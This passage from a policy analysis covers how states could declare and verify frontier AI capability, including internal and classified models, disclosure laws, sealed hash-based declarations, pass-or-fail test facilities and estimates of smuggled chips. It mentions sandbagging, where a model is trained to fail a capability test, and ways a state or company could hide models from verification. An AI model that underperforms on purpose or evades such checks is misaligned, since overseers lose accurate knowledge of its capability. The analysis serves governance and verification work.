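At the faster pace, a hidden model with a lead of only six weeks would break the sample clause's ceiling of 32 hours.

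The calculation assumes that internal models improve at the rate METR measured on public ones. If horizons inside companies doubled every three months, the six-month figure would be 108 hours. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues beyond 27 hours, which is already at the top of the range METR has measured. Testers find longer tasks increasingly hard to build and mark.

Test conditions have to match too. A company can use far more computing on its own model's work than customers buy. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests roughly 10,000 times more. A model with a time horizon of 86 hours would fail at about half of the tasks that long, so the figure would not mean that it could be trusted with two weeks of ordinary office work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, performance also drops substantially when people judge the whole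 result instead of an automatic check scoring it.

The time a model spends inside a company is different from its lead over public models. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each three months of progress better than the last, and holds each one for six weeks. For those six weeks, the company has a 48-hour model while the public has a 27-hour one. After the release there is no gap for about seven weeks, until the next model is ready. The gap averages six weeks of progress over the year, but on any particular day it is either three months or zero. A state that could choose the date of its declaration would pick a day just after a release.

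### What companies must tell governments

In principle, a government could fill in its declaration from reports that companies already have to make. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared several of the laws and found gaps in every one. The table adds Illinois and China:

| Law | Trigger | Content | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Internal use of models above 10^26 FLOP by developers with revenue over $500 million | Confidential summary of catastrophic risks | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | No duty to give scores |
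| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Much the same, plus registration of the developer | Every three months; registration renewed every two years | The register lists developers and omits their models |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus an independent audit | Audits every year from 2028 | No compulsory audit until 2028 |
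| EU AI Act | Release in the EU, and arguably internal use | Detailed report on release; general safety framework | Notice within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP | Lawyers dispute whether it covers internal models |
| China, generative AI measures of 2023 | Offering a service to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Filing within ten working days of launch | Exempts models not offered to the public |

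California and New York deal with internal use most directly, by requiring large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it evades human oversight. But a company can describe a risk as low without revealing how capable the model is. Companies must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Both laws exclude models below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which matters more now that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fall below it.

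Another problem is that the summaries go to state agencies in California and New York, while the US federal government would sign a declaration to China. California's officials may pass the summaries on to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require them to. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights. Kwon and Casper point out that this is circular, because officials would have to know which companies to ask, and a company that never releases its model gives them no sign that it has one.

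Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires outside audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An annual audit could still miss a model that a company trained, used and replaced between audits.

Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models depends on what counts as research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, reads the Act as covering internal use. On this reading, a company that builds a model into a system for its own staff has put that system into service, and Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing, but only before a system is put into service or a model is placed on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems that exist solely for scientific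 research, an exception Pistillo considers narrow. But some lawyers think a research exemption puts tests of unreleased agents outside the Act, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

Pistillo's reading seems the stronger one for a model that hundreds of engineers use every day to write production code, and weaker for one that only a test team has used. No court has settled the question. Even if Pistillo is right, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see only a general account of the company's safety process for a purely internal model, because the detailed reports aren't due until a model is released.

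China's measures exclude unreleased models most clearly, because they expressly exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Chinese officials may well learn more from informal contact with companies than the rules require them to disclose, but a rival state could not check that, and Beijing would have no filing to offer as proof.

A government would not learn the time horizon of the country's best model through any of these laws. Quarterly reports would also be too infrequent for the monthly declarations in the sample clause.

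### Building the government's own list

A government that wants a reliable list has to start with the companies. New York's register is a reasonable template, but the duty to register should fall on anyone with enough chips for a large training run, whether or not they call themselves an AI developer. Otherwise a bank or a carmaker could train a strong model without appearing on the register.

Each registered company would then report a large training run before it starts and again when it ends. The first notice would give the site, the number of chips, the planned FLOP and the expected finishing date. The second would give the FLOP actually used, the hash of the final weights and the model's score under the agreed test conditions. Officials could use the expected date in the first notice to tell when the second is overdue. If a run was due to finish in May and no second notice had come by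 June, an official would know which company to call, and the company would have to explain in writing why the run failed or was delayed.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report ongoing and planned training above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states collect similar notices from industry and declare certain chemical plants' planned activities 60 days before the year begins and their actual activities within 90 days of its end.

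Training notices alone would miss later improvements. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February. By March it may be much more capable, although the company could call each change immaterial. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A monthly declaration would require shortening the 90 days to a month, but only for the few most capable models. Charnock and colleagues would also have companies report the share of their internal computing used by internal models. A sudden jump in that share would be a useful warning that staff had started to rely on a new system.

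Next, a named officer should certify the company's return. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and they can be imprisoned for knowingly certifying false ones. An AI certificate might read: "On 1 March the company held no model with a time horizon above 32 hours, except those listed." This is State A's own claim limited to a single company, which is much easier to check because an officer can search the company's storage, read the logs of its clusters and question the head of every training team. The certificate should list those steps, because an officer who signs only to the best of their knowledge has a reason not to investigate.

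The government also needs auditors, and METR's work shows why outside review is useful and why voluntary terms are too weak. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In a later progress report, METR (2026) argues for assessing a whole company periodically instead of one model at each release, which is what a declaration needs. But under the terms of the four-company pilot, any participant could withdraw at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. A silent withdrawal would seriously undermine a national list, because the missing company would look the same as one with nothing to report. A statutory auditor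 would need a right of entry and a fee that didn't depend on the company's goodwill.

Penalties have to be large enough to deter the companies involved. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as a large developer, and 0.002% for a company with a hundred times the revenue. Kwon and Casper suggest fines that scale with revenue, a ban on releases until the company complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. They also want protection for whistleblowers, because no penalty works unless someone detects the violation. SB 53 offers this protection, but the RAISE Act does not.

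Honest corrections should carry little penalty if they are made quickly. The sample clause gives State A 14 days to correct an error after finding it, so a company that discovers a forgotten model should have perhaps two or three days to tell the government.

### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to dislike these disclosures. Anyone who reads a notice of a large training run learns that a new model is coming, months before competitors would otherwise know. Figures on computing reveal a company's priorities. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a shift towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own research, which is not what the governments want from an agreement.

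Even a company that cooperates with assessors may want to keep much of the evidence confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors access to a wide range of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help competing developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

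The usual answer is to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or auditors under a duty of confidence. This works tolerably well within a country, although Kwon and Casper note that companies also fear leaks through security breaches and transparency laws. A single government file on every unreleased model in the country would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

Companies have the strongest grounds to object to disclosing unreleased models in a capability declaration, because it goes to a rival state whose companies compete with them. Even a score alone reveals something useful. If State A declares an internal model with a 48-hour horizon, engineers elsewhere learn that such a model is possible with current chips. This is a reason to tell the rival only as much as the declaration's purpose requires. The government could hold the full list and declare only a ceiling, or it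 could delay the details of a model for a month or two while including it in the ceiling from the first day.

The objection about cost is weaker. Charnock and colleagues accept that long agent tests are expensive and hard to run reliably. But the largest developers already run such tests before each release, and testing one or two top models each month would add little. The burden would be greater for a university or a start-up, which is a reason to keep the threshold high enough to exempt them. Stix and colleagues also suggest that governments could offer access to energy or help with security in return. Help with security might make the tests worthwhile for a company that fears theft of its model weights.

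### Was the state lying, or did a company mislead it?

Suppose the rival discovers that State A had an unlisted model with an 86-hour horizon. The model is equally dangerous whoever hid it, but how the rival should respond depends on who did. If a company deceived the government, better audits might prevent a repeat, but if officials hid the model, their next declaration deserves very little trust.

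A company can mislead its government without lying. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the private one. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed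 Anthropic's early warning threshold. A government that copied the public sentence into a declaration would have repeated the company's favourable wording in good faith.

Some states will fall between lying and being misled. A government could repeal its reporting rules, ask its companies nothing and then sign a declaration that no official knows to be false. The rival should treat such a declaration much like a lie, because the state chose not to find out whether it was true.

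The rival can look for signs that officials knew. If a ministry was using the hidden model, had paid for it or had supplied its chips, a claim of ignorance is hard to believe. The number of companies that left something out also matters. One company might deceive its government for commercial reasons, but if three competitors all omitted their best cyber models in the same month, someone probably coordinated the omissions.

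State A could prepare evidence of its good faith by giving the rival, with each declaration, a hash of every company certificate that the declaration relies on. The hashes reveal nothing about the contents. If a hidden model is later discovered, State A can hand over the company's certificate, and the rival can check it against the hash to confirm that the text existed on the day of the declaration. A false certificate would then support State A's claim that the company had misled it.

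If an undeclared, more capable model is found inside a company in State A, the company's false certificate would not prove that it deceived the government. The government could have asked the company to sign it and promised a small fine if anyone found out. Heavy personal penalties make such a deal harder to arrange, because an executive facing years in prison has a strong reason to disclose the official's instruction. The rival should therefore watch whether State A prosecutes, opens the company's records to outside inspectors, and corrects the declaration within 14 days of the discovery. A lying state could do all of these things, but it would risk the accused revealing the deal.

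## Classified military and intelligence systems

State A's officials can use certificates and audits to learn what its companies have built. It is harder to learn which systems the armed forces and intelligence agencies run, because they may not want to tell even the officials who draft the declaration, let alone the rival state. How much this matters depends on whether their systems are more capable than the ones companies sell.

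### What runs on classified networks

Most of the classified AI that outsiders know about began as commercial products. The US War Department's May 2026 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that will put their AI on two sets of classified networks, IL6 and IL7. IL6 holds information up to the secret level (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the tools grew out of prototypes that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI agreed in July 2025 to build, under contracts worth up to $200 million each.

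The Pentagon can also swap one company's model for another's. After Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the department began moving its classified work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said about 90% of that work had moved by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said relying on a single model had been a mistake when the leading model can change every month.

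Other systems are adapted commercial models. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* describes two mild examples, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which are office assistants for military staff. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, has gone further. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the agency to adapt Mythos, the company's restricted hacking-capable model, for offensive operations.

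An agency may also want a model that refuses fewer requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published contract text about "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. Both OpenAI and the Pentagon say the phrase is not in any contract in force. The contract of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the company keeps control of its safety systems and supplies no "guardrails off" models, but adds that other AI companies have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers. OpenAI competes with those companies, so its claim about them should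 be treated with some caution.

Refusals can lower a model's test score. Suppose the public version of a model refuses 40 of the 100 hacking tasks in a test and solves half of the rest, for a score of 30. An equally skilled version that refuses only two and solves half of the rest scores 49.

A state could also train a model from scratch. No public record seems to show that either the US or Chinese government has trained one nearly as capable as the best commercial models. ChatBIT, a Chinese military model that Reuters reported on in 2024, was a version of Meta's freely available Llama that researchers had trained further on military dialogues.

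This is fairly good news for the drafter, because if State A's agencies also rely on adapted commercial models, most of their systems already belong to model families on its list. But the rival still lacks the score of the strongest variant, which may be classified.

### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence on China is in McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. The PLA asked suppliers for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other Chinese companies. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and flight path analysis, and another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A notice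 from Anhui province described a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" among its functions.

The PLA also sought chips. In the request that McFaul and Bresnick describe in most detail, from May 2025, a military laboratory asked for only sixteen H100s, to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of two open models. At 40% of their peak speed, sixteen H100s would need about 50 years for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but they are useful for running a model or making small changes to it. However, the documents include hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware, and McFaul and Bresnick say that they can't assess the total scale.

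McFaul and Bresnick conclude that, to their knowledge, China's leading AI companies, not its government, develop the country's most capable models. Their evidence is strong on what the PLA buys openly but much weaker on what it might build in secret, because a secret training programme would be unlikely to advertise for suppliers. The procurement documents do show that ordinary units treat commercial models as the best available.

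### Do secret systems lead commercial ones?

Many people assume that militaries and intelligence agencies don't have more capable models than companies do, because companies own most of the chips and employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models. The slow pace of military procurement supports this. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Microsoft's version for top-secret US networks went live only about 14 months later, in May 2024. An anonymous American official told Vincent that twenty minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But this is one person's account of an unclassified platform, and the official complained more about missing tools, such as agents and email access, than about weak models.

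Procurement can be faster when an agency badly wants a system. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic gave it to selected partners, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). This early access probably removed most of the NSA's lag behind Anthropic, but it didn't put the agency ahead of the company.

One of the Pentagon's $200 million prototype contracts could have paid for the computing in a frontier-scale training run, which weakens the argument about chips. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $200 million buys 100 million chip-hours, or 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. The contract would not have paid for the failed experiments that come before such a run, or for a team that knows what to try.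 Staff are the tighter limit, because it is hard for a government to hire a few hundred of the world's best-paid engineers without being noticed.

Even with the same weights, an agency may have a better system than a company. It holds data that no company has, such as unpublished security holes and stolen source code, and fine-tuning on this data takes far less compute than pretraining. It can give the model its own hacking tools. It can also use more compute on each task, because a company has to share its chips among millions of customers while an agency can use thousands of chips on one target. The sample clause limits the compute per attempt, so State A's declaration could be true and still mislead a defence planner about what its agencies can do. Asking for a second score at a much higher limit would help.

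The argument fails completely if the government takes over the companies' models or chips. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it would need a licence to export its most powerful models or even to transfer them within the country, and that the company cut off access that same night. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) shows how much the agency depended on a private supplier. But a government that can withdraw a model from everyone within hours could presumably write the order so that its own agencies keep it. It would then have a more capable model than the public could use, without having trained one itself. China has broader powers on paper, because its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition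 civilian property once it orders mobilisation.

A rival can reasonably assume for now that classified weights are no better than the best weights inside companies. This may not last, because a state that feels threatened has the motive and the means to change it.

### How existing agreements treat secrets

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that companies or ministries sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A company that sells one model to both hospitals and the army still has duties under the Act for the hospital version, but not for the army's. The exemption exists largely because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Two states negotiating with each other face no such limit, so the Act is a weaker precedent for excluding military AI than it seems.

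The Chemical Weapons Convention takes nearly the opposite approach. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the inspected state can't simply refuse. It may limit what the inspectors see, under rules called managed access. Its staff can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. They can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists. If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way.

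Inspectors in such a case would learn little about the building beyond whether it makes nerve agent. But the procedure is largely untested. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because governments feared that others would request inspections of them in return.

Managed access is harder to apply to AI. Inspectors searching for nerve agent know which substances to look for, and a chemical plant looks different from an office. A room of servers looks the same whether the model on them has a time horizon of 20 hours or 80. Covering the screens protects classified information but also hides how capable the model is, so inspectors would need a way to measure the model without seeing it.

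### Four ways to include secret systems

State A could bring its classified systems into the declaration in at least four ways:

| Method | What the rival learns | What the owner risks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling: "nothing classified exceeds Y" | A limit that it can't test | Revealing a lead whenever Y rises | The state lies and nothing leaks |
| Sealed declaration | Nothing, until a challenge | Losing a secret in each challenge | The state leaves the model off the sealed list too |
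| Pass-or-fail test | Whether one model is below Y | Theft of the weights | The state brings a weaker model |
| Capped exemption | The most compute that could be hidden | Revealing the rough size of its secret computing | The state copies in a strong model from elsewhere |

Declaring a ceiling on the capability of secret systems reveals the least about them. If State A uses the same 32-hour ceiling for secret and commercial systems, its rival learns only that the secret systems aren't far ahead, whereas a higher ceiling for the secret ones would suggest that they are. Once an agency's model passes 32 hours, State A must either raise the ceiling, which reveals the advance, or break its word. But outsiders can't check whether State A is keeping to the ceiling. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a rule about models is mostly a matter of identifying which models exist so that they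 can be tested, and a ceiling alone identifies none.

The rival would have to rely on leaks, which can be badly garbled. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". According to Defense One, a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorised security exercise. A rival that had cited Warner's account as proof that the US had exceeded a capability ceiling would have had to retract the accusation.

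In a sealed declaration, State A lists all its classified systems and their scores, and gives the rival only a hash of the text, as with the company certificates. If the rival later has grounds for a challenge, State A hands over the text for checking. The text has to include a long random number. Otherwise the rival could take a sentence like "Our best classified model has a time horizon of 41 hours", hash a version for every number of hours from 1 to 500, and see which hash matched. State A should also hash each entry separately, so that it can reveal one without revealing the others, and add blank entries so that the rival can't count its systems. Philippe, Glaser and Felten worked out a scheme like this for nuclear warheads in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019).

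A hash doesn't prove that the text was true, and a state that wants to hide a model can leave it out of the sealed list as easily as out of a public one. But the state can't change the list afterwards. If the rival finds a secret model at a known site, a missing entry shows a clear violation, while an existing entry can ease tension on both sides. The agreement needs a limit on challenges, perhaps two a year, so that the rival can't use them to gather secrets. It also needs a rule for refusals. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a violation.

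A pass-or-fail test lets the rival measure whether a model's capability is below a set ceiling. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a data centre that can run computations without exposing private data. Both states would inspect and verify its machines and code beforehand. State A would bring its model in encrypted form, and the rival would bring test tasks that State A had never seen. The data centre would run the test, display "pass" if the model scored below the ceiling, and erase everything else.

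Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a device that would measure plutonium in a closed container and show only a red or green light. They never put it into use. One difficulty was trust, since the owner feared that the device would leak secrets and the inspector feared that the owner had rigged it. A computer raises the same doubts, and anyone who breaks into it can also copy the model. Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.

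The number of tests also needs a limit. If the rival can choose a new threshold each time, six answers are enough to find a score between 1 and 64 hours, because each answer halves the range. A fixed threshold prevents this. Neither measure helps against a state that wants to look weak and brings a model it has trained to fail. Harack and colleagues list this trick, called sandbagging, among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation. State A could also bring its second-best model. A sealed list makes that harder, because the rival could pick an entry at random and check that the model's hash matches, but the rival could never pick a model that was left off the list.

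The capped exemption requires no testing. State A may keep a stated number of chips entirely secret but must account for all the rest. The rival learns how much computing the secret systems could have used, and from that can estimate a rough limit on their capability. In a close precedent, the IAEA's standard nuclear safeguards agreement of 1972 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, but requires it to keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. The agency has no right to classified knowledge of the use itself.

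It is hard to choose how many chips to exempt. An H100 at 40% of peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so a cap of 800 chips would just about prevent an undeclared 10^25 FLOP training run within a year. But 800 chips is very few for an army, because a model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 H100s just to fit in memory, so 800 could run at most 32 copies. If State A instead exempts 1% of its 5,000,000 chips, its agencies can run 2,000 copies, but they could also complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days. One compromise is to allow more chips but forbid fast connections between groups of them, which would require someone to inspect the cables. Fast connections matter much more for training a model than for running one.

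A cap on chips also does not stop State A from copying a company's best weights onto the exempt machines and fine-tuning them there. The public list would then include the model family but omit its strongest member. A cap therefore works best with a ceiling and a sealed list, both of which State A could provide within weeks. The cap can follow once the two sides can count chips, and the test facility can follow once someone has built one that both sides trust.

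### The case for an unlimited exemption

Suppose State A declares, "No model we hold has a time horizon above 32 hours, except classified ones." No discovery could refute this. If the rival finds a model with an 86-hour horizon, State A can reply that it was classified, and if it wasn't, an official can classify it the same day. Companies could use the same exception by training their best model under a defence contract. The rival would learn something about the products State A's companies sell, but it could learn most of that by buying them.

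There is still a serious case that states will insist on a full exemption for classified military and intelligence systems. The NSA is reportedly using Mythos for offensive work, and the Financial Times account suggests it could break into networks in China or Iran. Telling Beijing how well the model hacks would warn a possible target. The Pentagon also rejected Anthropic's contract limits because it wanted software for "all lawful purposes", so it is unlikely to welcome limits from an adversary. Even agreements among friendly states leave out this area. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention excludes national defence and doesn't oblige its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic about verification in general, expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain politically difficult even with the best methods.

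That case is convincing for details such as what a model does, whom it targets and which data it learned from, but less so for totals. In 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile without revealing how to build one. A chip allowance or a single ceiling is a total of this kind, and declaring it would require an intelligence agency to reveal much less than an inspection would. If governments refuse even that at first, the drafter should limit the declaration to commercial systems and say so in its title, so that nobody mistakes it for a claim about all of the state's frontier systems.

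## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A cap on secret chips is only useful if the rival knows roughly how many chips State A has in total. State A has declared 5,000,000 H100-equivalents. The rival can check that number by estimating the total from its own sources, comparing its estimate with the declaration, and looking for any chips that seem to be missing.

### Why count chips?

A rival could instead try to monitor State A's algorithms or its electricity use. Monitoring algorithms is nearly impossible, because an engineer can memorise a new training method and take it abroad, and developing one often takes little equipment. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty proposal, cites early research which found that about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100 chips provide.

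Electricity use is easier to measure, but a large load doesn't show that a site holds AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and so do several hundred ordinary data centres of that size or larger. Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a figure for computing per watt that grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster that needs 10 megawatts today could be replaced in three years by an equally powerful one that needs 2.4.

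The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier developers need it. Very few companies can make the necessary chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, three companies make the fast memory, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the processors. Ordinary chips are a poor substitute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The main exception to this concentration is China's growing chip industry, which is harder for outsiders to monitor.

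### Estimating the stock

The rival's estimate is a simple sum:

stock = chips made at home + legal imports + smuggled imports − exports − failed chips

Legal imports are usually the most certain item, especially if the rival's own companies sold the chips. Home production is harder to estimate. Suppose a factory processes 2,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips. It makes 720,000 working chips a year if half of the chips work, but 576,000 if 40% do. Outsiders seldom know this share, called the yield, so they also look for other limits on production, such as the supply of fast memory. MIRI suggests that inspectors inside the factories count components at several stages and confirm the disposal of defective ones. Otherwise a state could record good chips as defective and send them to a secret site.

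A state could also hide old chips by reporting working ones as dead. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long chips last. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the training about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have died within a year at that rate, but technicians can repair many such faults. A sensible rule would let a state remove a dead chip from its count only after showing it to inspectors.

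### Two ways to estimate smuggling

China is the best-studied case because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the total AI computing power in China.

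One of Epoch's two methods starts by counting chips that left the legal supply chain outside China. Allegations in indictments and news reports add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the roughly 50,000 missing chips went to China, so Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

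Epoch AI discounts the doubtful allegations, then scales the result up to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has been detected, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This guess largely determines the estimate. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really arrived, a detection rate of 10% implies a total of 1.5 million, a rate of 25% implies 600,000, and a rate of 80% implies fewer than 190,000. Varying the detection rate alone therefore covers nearly all of Epoch's range for this method, which is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

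The other method estimates sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers, which it puts at 38 to 150 in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, by the number of chips each one sells, usually between 200 and 12,000 a year. It adds a little under a fifth of the total for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives a median of about 700,000 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch's headline figure is a weighted blend of the two methods.

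Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the two methods should agree, and they roughly do. Some of the same cases appear in both, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. The dealer model also relies heavily on a 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist at the Center for a New American Security, as does the analyst Aqib Zakaria's separate estimate of 452,000. If reporters have overlooked a major smuggling route, all these estimates are probably too low.

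Trade records can reveal such routes but are little help in estimating totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the average price the institutions paid, those shipments would contain about 440 chips. Epoch's median estimate is more than a thousand times the two figures combined. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

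### State A's missing chips

The rival's balance for State A might look like this, in H100-equivalents:

| Item | Central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Made at home | 1,600,000 | 1,450,000 to 1,750,000 |
| Legal imports | 3,700,000 | 3,670,000 to 3,730,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 170,000 | 75,000 to 410,000 |
| Exports | −70,000 | −80,000 to −60,000 |
| Failures | −200,000 | −290,000 to −110,000 |
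| Total | 5,200,000 | 5,000,000 to 5,500,000 |

The figures are invented, but the smuggling range has the same proportions as Epoch's. The range for the total is narrower than the sum of all the worst cases, because the rival is unlikely to be wrong about everything in the same direction. (To get it, square the errors on each side, add them, and take the square root. This assumes that the errors are unrelated.)

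State A declared 5,000,000 chips, so the central estimate is that 200,000 are missing from its declaration, with a range of 0 to 500,000.

Smuggled chips make up only about 3% of the stock, but they cause most of the uncertainty at the top of the estimated range. If the rival could confirm the smuggling figure exactly, the top would fall from 5.50 million to 5.38 million, whereas confirming home production would lower it only to 5.46 million. Home production matters more at the bottom of the range, which would rise from 5.00 million to 5.07 million if the rival confirmed it, compared with 5.02 million for smuggling. So a rival that fears the worst case should investigate smuggling, while one that mainly wants to know whether anything is missing should study State A's factories.

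A rival investigating smuggling has to find out how much of it goes unnoticed. If the rival has evidence of 42,500 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 25% implies the total of 170,000 in the table, but a rate of 10% implies 425,000.

A gap of 200,000 would not prove that State A has a secret data centre. Some of the chips may be in warehouses, waiting for a power connection. Others may belong to private buyers who smuggled them in without their government's knowledge. The two sides may also convert older or less common chips into H100-equivalents differently, and a 4% disagreement would explain the whole gap. State A should therefore declare its chips by model number and let the rival do the conversion. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with what they call "material unaccounted for", which is rarely exactly zero even at plants where nothing has been diverted.

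The balance can also miss a real violation. Suppose State A declares all 5.2 million chips but has moved 200,000 of them from a listed data centre to a secret one. The totals would still match. To catch this, the rival has to know where the chips are as well as how many exist.

### Owners are easier to find than locations

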